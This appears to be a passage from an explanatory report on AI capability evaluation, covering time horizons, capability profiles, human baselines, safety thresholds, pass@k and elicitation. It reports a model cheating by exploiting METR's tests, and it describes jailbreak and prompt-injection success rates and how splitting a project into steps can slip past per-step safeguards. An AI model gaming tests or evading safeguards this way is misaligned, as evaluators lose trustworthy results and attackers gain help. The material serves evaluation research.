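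In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami, Jain and Sinha repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also succeeded about 20% of the time. Its performance collapsed when they changed the question, for example by offering a list of concepts to choose from. But it could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The model apparently had some access to an injection's strength, though its ability to identify the injected concept depended heavily on the wording of the question. Neither experiment shows whether a model has feelings or is aware of anything in the way a person is.

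### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a model's reliability as a length of time. It gives the model tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, and the model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length means the person's working time, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much faster.

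If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*a*)

The number *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever *a* is.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Both figures are points on the same curve, so neither is more correct. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, *a* would be about 0.84, and the curve would give the following results.

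| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. They would be the same for a model that did every task under 16 hours and none above. The 99% row is an extrapolation, but it suggests that someone who needs a model to be right nearly every time may be able to rely on it only for tasks much shorter than 16 hours.

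A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each task of that length, since a model that reliably succeeds at some kinds of task and fails at others could produce the same curve.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its set of tasks has too few long ones. Past that point, small changes in the results can change the estimate a lot. With the curve above, if success on 16-hour tasks rose from 50% to 70%, and success on other tasks rose to match, the 50% horizon would increase from 16 hours to about 44.

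The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, were even more sensitive. The model cheated on some tasks, getting a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under a treatment in between. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

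The highest of the three figures is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three describe the same attempts by the same model. More trials would have made each figure more precise but would not have removed the difference, which comes from a yes-or-no decision about which attempts count as successes. One can reasonably count cheating as failure, since a person who asked for working software and got a rigged test would not think the job was done. But a model that finds a way to rig the test has shown some skill, as Clever Hans did, and we can't tell from the attempt whether it could also have done the work honestly.

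## Capability profiles and comparison with the range of human performance

A time horizon describes a model with one number, so two models with the same horizon may be good at different things. A *capability profile* has a separate estimate for each of several capabilities, like the profiles Birch and colleagues proposed for animal consciousness. Ideally, it also shows how uncertain each estimate is.

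Puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, are a good example. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 100 such puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three example pairs and ten test grids per puzzle. The table gives some of their results for two models whose weights anyone can download.

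| Concept | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 80% | 83% |
| Above and below | 75% | 73% |
| Inside and outside | 61% | 58% |
| Same and different | 44% | 36% |
| Order | 28% | 40% |
| Counting | 28% | 33% |
| Average of all 16 concepts | 58% | 63% |

Qwen has the higher average, but Gemma is better at telling whether things are the same. Someone who needed a model for that kind of work and chose by the average would pick the worse one.

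A profile can also mislead, because every row needs its own valid test. Both models did badly at counting, but these puzzles require the solver to show the count by drawing coloured bars or stripes over the grid. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that this format may be part of the problem. If so, the counting score partly measures how well the models draw bars and stripes.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

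In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a profile that compares AI systems with people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They divide those abilities into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

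An evaluator would give many private tests of each faculty to both a system and a large sample of people, under the same conditions. The profile would show what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. The framework is only a plan so far, and its example profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

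A system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties has been described as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it may be a different half each time. If the faculties were unrelated and a system scored exactly at the median on all ten, only about one person in 1,000 would score below it on every faculty, and about the same number would score above it on every faculty. The real figures would be higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Even so, a system that met this standard would have fewer weak points than most people.

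Burnell and colleagues want every estimate reported with its uncertainty. It has several sources: AI systems give different answers to the same question, the tasks may be badly worded or too alike, and a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure. Repeating the test reduces only the uncertainty from varying answers. Uncertainty also builds up across a profile. If the errors are independent, an evaluator who is 95% sure that a system is above the median on each of ten faculties can be only about 60% sure that this is true of all ten.

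It can also be unclear which capability a test measures. A system that looks up a historical date online shows that it can search, but gives little evidence about its memory. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools. They accept that a model may then seem more intelligent because of the software around it.

A more basic objection is that the ten categories come from research on people and may not fit machines. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties won't matter for AI systems and that some machine abilities will have no place on the list. Text is an awkward case. People take it in through their eyes or fingers, while a language model receives it directly as tokens, so there is no human ability to compare this with. (They suggest that AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who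 reads it.)

Mondorf and colleagues have some evidence that human concepts fit a model's internal activity to some extent, but less well than the operations a puzzle requires, such as recolouring or moving an object. They compared the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B as it processed different puzzles, and checked whether puzzles of the same type produced more similar activity than puzzles of different types. When they grouped the puzzles by operation, this was true in up to 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. At the same point in the model, grouping the puzzles by the 16 human concepts gave 64.5%. They haven't shown that the model relies on either grouping when it solves a puzzle.

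### The average person, the best person or everybody

"Human level" is ambiguous in much the same way as "chimpanzees recognise themselves". In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of ARC puzzles. The people who tried them scored 60% on average, but each puzzle had been solved by at least two of them. The human score can therefore be given as 60% or 100%, and whether a model that scores 80% is well above or well below human level depends on which figure is used.

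The 100% is a group result, and no single person may have achieved it. Suppose three people try three puzzles and each fails a different one. They average 67%, and two people have solved each puzzle, but nobody has solved all three. Finding two solvers is a good way to check that a puzzle is possible, but it doesn't measure how many people could solve it.

A competition's target may also be far from the human average. A 2024 contest on the original ARC puzzles offered $600,000 for a program that got more than 85% right. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

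Which people to compare a model with depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who wonders whether a model could do a clerk's job should compare it with typical clerks. Someone who hopes a model will solve a problem nobody has solved should compare it with the best people in the field. Burnell and colleagues are right to prefer comparison with the whole distribution of human performance, which is the most informative standard because it shows how both the typical person and the best person in the sample perform.

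Percentiles don't show how far apart people's scores are, however. Suppose nearly all adults score between 98% and 100% on a simple test of keeping track of hidden objects. A system that scored 96% would be near the bottom of the distribution, although it scored only a few points lower than most of them. If people's scores on another test ran from 20% to 90%, a difference of two points would hardly change a system's rank. Printing the raw scores next to the percentiles would help.

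A system's percentile also depends on which people are sampled. Burnell and colleagues propose sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many real tasks depend on skills that people learn at school. Including people with less schooling would probably raise the same system's percentile. Comparing systems with the top of the distribution also requires a large sample. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population, so a system could outperform everyone in the sample and still do worse than many people outside it.

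### Inferring levels from a mixed set of tests

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, build capability profiles from existing benchmarks. They compare this to assessing a high jumper. An athlete who clears 85% of her jumps may be excellent or may have chosen low bars. Someone who knows the height of each bar can estimate how high she can jump and predict whether she will clear a new bar.

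To find the height of the bars, the researchers listed 18 capabilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (a question doesn't need the capability) to 5 (it needs a very high level). Two language models then rated nearly 20,000 benchmark questions on every scale. The researchers dropped two capabilities, attention and remembering to do something later, because the ratings for them differed greatly. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that needed one capability often needed certain others too.

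A statistical model connects these ratings with the answers. For each capability that a question needs, the *margin*, *m*, is the system's level minus the level the question demands. With the settings that the researchers chose, the formula comes to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*) × the average of *e*^(−*m*))

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *α* is a constant that sets how easy the questions are overall. Suppose *α* is 0 and a question needs two capabilities. A system that is half a level above the demand on both has a 62% chance of success. A system that is two levels above the demand on one and one level below it on the other has the same average margin but only a 41% chance. Weaknesses therefore count for more than strengths, though a strength can partly make up for a weakness.

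The researchers then estimate the levels that best explain each system's right and wrong answers, with a 95% interval for each level. They tested three Google and three OpenAI systems. The table shows the average results for the six, and its last column gives the approximate half-width of a 95% interval for a single system.

| Capability | Correct answers on questions that need it | Estimated level | Margin of error |
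|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 59% | 5.6 | ±0.7 |
| Social cognition | 65% | 4.1 | ±0.8 |
| Language | 59% | 4.0 | ±0.7 |
| Information integration and control | 59% | 3.7 | ±0.7 |
| Episodic memory | 56% | 3.2 | ±0.8 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57% | 2.0 | ±0.4 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 57% | 1.2 | ±0.3 |
| Object permanence | 46% | 0.3 | ±0.3 |

All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest levels overall, stood out most in action planning, at 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best system.

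The intervals help a reader decide how seriously to take a difference. If two systems had language levels of 4.0 and 3.5, each with the margin in the table, their intervals would overlap a lot. Assuming independent errors, the system with the higher estimate would still have about an 82% chance of being better. The overlap would therefore not justify calling the two equal, though their ranking would remain uncertain.

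Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most in their work, and used the answers to weight the levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated the most suitable system for all 18 kinds of work activity, such as analysing data and building rapport with clients. A single average would also have put it first among the six systems. The profile is more useful for explaining where the systems differ, and it changes the order of the lower-ranked ones. For example, GPT-4o mini leads the four weaker systems at building rapport. The suitability scores only compare systems, so a high score doesn't mean that a system would do the job well, and the researchers recommend trying it out first.

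#### What the levels can be compared with

The table gives these systems a much higher estimated level for semantic memory (knowing facts) than for instrumental reasoning (reasoning about how to use things), although they answered nearly the same share of questions correctly for both. The size of the gap depends on how Prunty and colleagues wrote the scales and on the formula. The researchers call semantic memory the systems' greatest strength, but that requires levels to be comparable across scales, and they don't assume that level 4 on one scale is equivalent to level 4 on another.

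Comparing two systems on the same scale is safer, but it also depends on an assumption. Raising all of a system's levels by 1 and lowering *α* by 1 would leave the formula's predictions unchanged, so the answers alone can't show whether a system is more capable or the questions are easier for it. Prunty and colleagues therefore use one *α* for all six systems. In a simulation with 20 artificial agents, the estimated overall levels correlated at 0.98 with the true ones when the agents shared an *α*, but at only 0.12 when each had its own. Because the levels and *α* can shift together, a semantic memory level of 5.6 doesn't necessarily mean that a system can handle demands of 5.6, especially since hardly any question demanded even level 4 of any capability.

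The researchers generated the simulated agents' answers with the same formula they then used to estimate the agents' levels. The test therefore shows that the method works if the formula is right, but not that real AI systems follow the formula. The 95% intervals also rely on the formula and the ratings being correct. They would be just as narrow if the questions rated as needing object permanence really tested careful reading, which is a serious possibility because most of the benchmarks consist of text.

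No people have taken these tests yet, so the levels can't be compared with human ones. Prunty and colleagues hope to profile workers on the same scales.

### One set of tasks, two questions

*Just aware enough* proposes awareness profiles for machines as different as a language model and a swarm of robots. It defines awareness as the ability to take in, store and use information to reach a goal, whether or not the machine feels anything. It suggests five provisional dimensions: awareness of space, of time, of the machine's own body, of its own thinking, and of what it can do in a given situation. The profile compares a machine's awareness with what its job requires, so it doesn't need a human baseline.

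The proposal uses a *battery*, a varied set of tasks, both to establish that a machine has an ability and to map its limits. A robot that finds its way across a warehouse once may have been lucky. If it succeeds repeatedly, in different light and with the obstacles moved, the evaluator can conclude that it can navigate, which answers the yes-or-no question. The same trials provide a graded description of how consistent it is, how well it copes when something goes wrong, and how far the ability extends to new conditions.

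More awareness does not always improve performance. *Just aware enough* describes an experiment in which a robot swarm did a simulated or physical task of a kind common in warehouses, with varying detail about where boxes were and about its own faults. The swarm was not most efficient when it had the most detail about both. In the formula that Prunty and colleagues use, by contrast, a higher level can never make success less likely.

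Different machines would need different tasks, as different animals do, which makes their profiles hard to compare. Nobody can give a warehouse robot and a program that reads medical scans the same test of spatial awareness. *Just aware enough* acknowledges that comparisons between very different machines will be more speculative, and that comparative psychologists still dispute whether adapted tests measure the same ability in different species. The paper offers a plan for evaluation and reports no new measurements.

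### Transitive inference, with and without words

Someone who knows that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C can work out that A is bigger than C. Psychologists call this *transitive inference* and have tested it in animals from rats to wasps. In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, Rane and colleagues (2025) gave versions of the test to GPT-4o to show what AI evaluators could learn from animal research, such as testing rival explanations, varying the materials and studying how a subject fails.

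In the easier versions, the prompt stated how each item compared with the next, using either "bigger than" or ">", and GPT-4o had to compare two items. The items were animal names in their true order of size, animal names in reverse order (as if a mouse were bigger than an elephant), or random strings of characters.

The hardest version copied the animal test in which A is always correct against B, B against C, and so on. GPT-4o learned from feedback on pairs drawn from seven unrelated words, A to G, and after 60 trials had to choose between the words in new pairs, such as B and F. The researchers left A and G out of the new pairs because A had always been correct and G never had, so a subject could have got pairs containing them right without reasoning.

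| Version of the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Short lists, A or C and B or D | 100% |
| Animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Feedback only, no stated comparison | 40%, roughly chance |

An evaluator who used only the short lists would have concluded that GPT-4o can do transitive inference, but the feedback version alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. Rane and colleagues warn against sweeping conclusions of either kind, although they also say that GPT-4o lacks a generalisable ability. A more informative description is that GPT-4o made these inferences nearly every time when the prompt stated the comparisons, less often when those comparisons contradicted common knowledge about animals, and apparently not at all from feedback. This describes breadth, and it applies only to GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

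The feedback version may also test whether the model infers that the words have an order, which the feedback doesn't guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five trials, and it may have failed later because it didn't infer an order, rather than because it couldn't reason from one. An evaluator could check by telling the model that the seven words have a fixed order and repeating the test. Animals face the same ambiguity, and many still choose correctly, though they may not do so by reasoning.

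### Right answers from unintended rules

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says AI researchers do too little of this kind of checking. One of her examples is a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each puppet about half the time. The original researcher disputed this, but in 2024 a repeat of the experiment in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

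Mitchell and her colleagues looked for a similar problem in AI systems with ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles about the same 16 concepts that Mondorf and colleagues later used. Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) to state the rule as well as produce the grid. According to Mitchell, when the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

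The models received the puzzle grids as text, with an arbitrary number for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave this rule, but Gemini's was to sort the shapes by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples because of a pattern in the colour numbers, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the intended rule was to pick the middle colour, a similar unintended rule happened to produce the correct answer, so someone who looked only at the grids would have credited the model with understanding "middle".

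The 90% figure for people is uncertain because it excludes rules that couldn't be classified. Beger and colleagues found that about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but they couldn't classify another 19% or so because the rule was missing or unclear. That leaves about 74% with the intended rule, or about 90% of those they could classify. If every unclassified rule had been unintended, people would have done about as well as o3, which gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids. It is much more likely that many of the unclear rules were badly worded versions of the intended one, so people probably did better than o3, but nobody knows by how much.

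People also saw the puzzles as pictures. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have used the same shortcuts as the models if they had seen the puzzles as numbers, but nobody has tested this. The models' scores depended heavily on the format. People got 73% of the grids right. With text, o3 did slightly better than people, getting up to 77% right, but with pictures it did far worse, getting at most 29% right even when it could write programs to analyse them.

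Accuracy overstated the models' abilities with text and understated them with pictures. In that picture test, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but the right grid for only 29%. It often worked out the rule but made a mistake in applying it. A stated rule may not be the one a model used, but the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined.

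Testing a model on several grids per puzzle also helps show whether it has the right rule, since a wrong rule is unlikely to give the right answer every time. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model that Mondorf and colleagues tested, got at least one of the ten grids right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had had the same 63% chance of success on every grid, it would have got all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles, so it was much more consistent on some puzzles than on others.

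The 23% also can't be read as the share of puzzles that the model understood, because a solver that knew the rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would complete all ten only 60% of the time. Some failures may also have come from having only three examples per puzzle. A much smaller model, trained only on these puzzles, got all ten grids right on 2% of them with three examples per puzzle and on 58% with 24. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test people on their puzzles, but people got only 73% of the grids right in the easier ConceptARC, so many would probably also miss at least one of the ten grids.

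## Yes-or-no safety thresholds and what an evaluation should report

A developer may know a lot about a model's strengths and weaknesses and still have only a few choices, such as releasing it, holding it back or releasing it with extra protections. Some developers therefore set *thresholds*, levels of capability at which they commit to act. A threshold turns graded evidence into a yes or a no. It also lets staff know in advance which safeguards they will need, so they can start building them before a model reaches the threshold.

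Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" ("hardened" means given extra protection against attack) and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

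OpenAI's framework requires a yes-or-no answer, but its conditions contain matters of degree. "Many" refers to breadth without specifying a number. "Can" doesn't specify whether one success in fifty attempts is enough. Someone at OpenAI has to decide both before the framework can be used to reach an answer.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened security around the model, began monitoring it wherever it acted as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified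 Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI model placed at that level. OpenAI released it two days later, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

It makes sense to act before the answer is yes if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 20 times as much damage as protecting a harmless one. If *q* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected damage is 20*q* from leaving it unprotected and 1 − *q* from protecting it. Protecting it is better when *q* is above 1/21, or about 5%. A developer who was 90% sure that the model was harmless should therefore still protect it. Nobody knows the real ratio, and unnecessary protection has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may sometimes stop legitimate work, including work on defending computers.

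The strongest evidence for a yes came from OpenAI's security experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and weren't allowed to give it any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

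Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear-cut. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target, and it failed all seven challenges in the hardest group.

OpenAI's successes still count despite Irregular's failures, because a model that has broken into a hardened browser once has shown that it can. Kanzi's result likewise shows that at least one ape can follow imaginary juice, if that is really what he was doing. But a browser and an operating system are only two systems, and the first condition requires many. Irregular's results show considerable breadth on ordinary targets but none on the best-protected ones. On the published evidence, OpenAI's designation is easier to defend as a precaution than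 as a measurement.

### One verdict and two sets of safeguards

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns the development of new ones. Anthropic (2026), which summarises its tests in an online Transparency Hub, says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, doesn't reach CB-2, but the company treats it as having reached CB-1. By 2 October, Anthropic had reached the same verdicts on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the earlier Claude Opus 5.

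These four models have the same verdicts, but Anthropic doesn't consider them equally dangerous. It rates Haiku 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities that matter for new biological weapons. It also gives Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than the other three models, and these restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm. So the company relies on a finer scale than its two thresholds when it decides which safeguards a model needs.

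A yes-or-no verdict can also hide how confident the developer is. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this a much less clear judgment than for its previous models. Someone who read only "not CB-2" for each model would have missed this drop in confidence.

The threshold itself can also change. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reports that CB-2 used to be about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. CB-2 now requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but a "no" under the old wording may not mean the same thing as a "no" under the new one. Readers can tell only if each verdict is reported with the definition used to reach it.

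### When one success is enough

A shop's refund agent has to succeed nearly every time, but someone who wants to break into a bank may need a model to succeed only once. The relevant measure for the attacker is pass@k, the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts. With *n* independent attempts, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success on each. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts would have the following results.

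| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

An evaluator who ran this model 100 times would probably see no successes and might report that it can't do the task. But popular models have so many users that 100,000 attempts is a realistic number. If the harm is serious enough, a very low success rate may therefore be as worrying as a higher one.

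OpenAI scores some of its tests by whether the model succeeds in at least one of several attempts. On one cyber benchmark, Astra gets full credit for a task if any of its five attempts succeeds completely. On another, it solved 99.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts.

The company also measures how well its models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. In one version, the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model has to refuse safely every time. The model's score is then its pass^k, and the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − pass^k.

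An attacker's chance of success can be much higher over several attempts than on one. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten such prompts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 59%. This isn't an estimate of the success rate in practice, because OpenAI puts other safeguards around the model and chose the prompts to be unusually difficult.

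### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but often they aren't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has information essential to an attack. If it does, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. The first attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, as in the table. But the chance of success within 100,000 attempts is only 1%, because more attempts don't help if the model lacks the information.

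In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that a model will read and obey them. In Anthropic's tests of Haiku 5.5, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time. Their success rate within 150 attempts would depend on how the risk is spread across scenarios. It would be about 52% if every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success, but still 7.1% if that share of scenarios were always vulnerable and the rest never were. The truth is probably in between. The scenarios clearly don't all carry the same risk, since the rate within 15 attempts was 24.4% when the model was operating a computer through its screen and only 0.2% when it was writing code.

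Attempts also cost money. If each attempt costs $5 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker would spend $50,000 on average before succeeding. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discusses Drew Breunig's argument that models find more flaws the more people spend on running them. If so, owners would have to spend more on looking for flaws than attackers will to protect a system. Security would then depend on how much a target is worth to an attacker as well as on the model's success rate.

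Developers can ban an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of getting the attacker permanently banned and a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the attacker would succeed before being banned only about 1% of the time. With a hundred such attackers, however, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Bans help much less if people can easily open new accounts.

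Some harms require a long series of successes. If a project has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete all 20 only 12% of the time. OpenAI says it worries less about a single dangerous answer in biology partly for this kind of reason, since an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. But this protection is weaker if failed steps can be retried. A second try at each failed step raises the chance of completing all 20 to 82%. Splitting a project into steps can also help an attacker, because each step may look harmless to a safeguard that examines it separately.

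None of this settles whether actual harm will follow. Epoch AI reports that sceptics have pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but did not cause a catastrophe when it launched. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who expected an immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because a few months without one are compatible with a substantial yearly risk, and safeguards may have prevented some attacks.

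### What ten runs can show

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and did so in 3 of 10 runs. Those three runs are enough to show that the model can complete the attack.

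The model's success rate remains uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. The institute also reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps per run. Since the successful runs completed all 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18. Reporting the average number of steps helps distinguish a model that nearly finishes from one that fails at the start, although both would score zero if only complete runs counted.

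The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 runs. The interval for its success rate runs from about 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more runs about 26% of the time, so the jump from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. A real improvement is more likely because the later version also finished a second simulation, in 3 of 10 runs, that the earlier version had failed to finish.

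Small differences between reports of the same model matter even less. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 2 of 10 runs, while the institute's later post reports 3 of 10. Readers should want to know whether these were the same runs, but a difference of one success in ten runs should hardly change their view of the model.

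A model that fails every attempt at a task may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is *p*, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^10, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten failures in ten attempts therefore give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 26%, meaning that higher success rates would produce ten straight failures less than 5% of the time. A model with a 26% success rate would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

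| Runs without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For larger numbers of runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a success rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens for each run of its simulations, so 30,000 runs could use three trillion tokens. Evaluators are unlikely to do this for every task that matters. Developers who say that a rare success is unlikely therefore have to rely partly on other evidence, such as how far the failed runs got.

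### Failures that come from the test

More runs don't help if the test prevents the model from succeeding. Evaluators use prompts, tools and time to bring out what a model can do, which they call *elicitation*. If they do too little of it (*under-elicitation*), the model scores below its real ability. The dogs that followed a distracting container instead of the reward had the same problem.

An evaluation can underestimate a model's capabilities simply by giving it too few tokens. To compare models over time, the AI Security Institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the institute's six longest tasks with that limit, and on the sixth as well when the limit was removed. The institute acknowledges that the limit and its simple agent software understate what models can do. It keeps the limit because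 the best models would otherwise succeed so often that it couldn't calculate a time horizon.

A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. The second simulation was meant to test attacks on industrial systems, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts that dealt with ordinary computers. The AI Security Institute was therefore right not to conclude that the model was bad at the industrial parts. A table showing only "not completed" would have left out where the model got stuck.

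Refusals raise a similar problem. One of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI regards a score of 80%, the level of an expert consensus, as a sign of High capability. Astra refused to answer some of the questions fully or at all, because OpenAI trains it not to help with dangerous biology. Whether Astra reaches 80% depends on how these questions are counted.

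| Treatment of refusals | Score | Above 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 38 of 60 (63%) | No |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44 (86%) | Yes |
| Count them as successes | 54 of 60 (90%) | Yes |

OpenAI reports the first and third figures and relies on the third, which it describes as a conservative upper bound. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its own tests. For a safety decision, 63% is clearly the wrong figure to use, since a jailbreak might get the model to answer the questions it refused. (OpenAI thinks this test may have become too easy for current models and is considering retiring it.)

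Another solution is to test a version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for a task of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. That version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, both well below the 0.60 that OpenAI had provisionally chosen as a warning sign. Refusals therefore don't explain the low score. The model may still do better with other tools or more time, so OpenAI describes its evaluations in general as a lower bound on what a model can do.

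Tests can also overstate a capability. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in its training data. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by using a different one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorization alone doesn't explain its results.

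### What a model can do and what it tends to do

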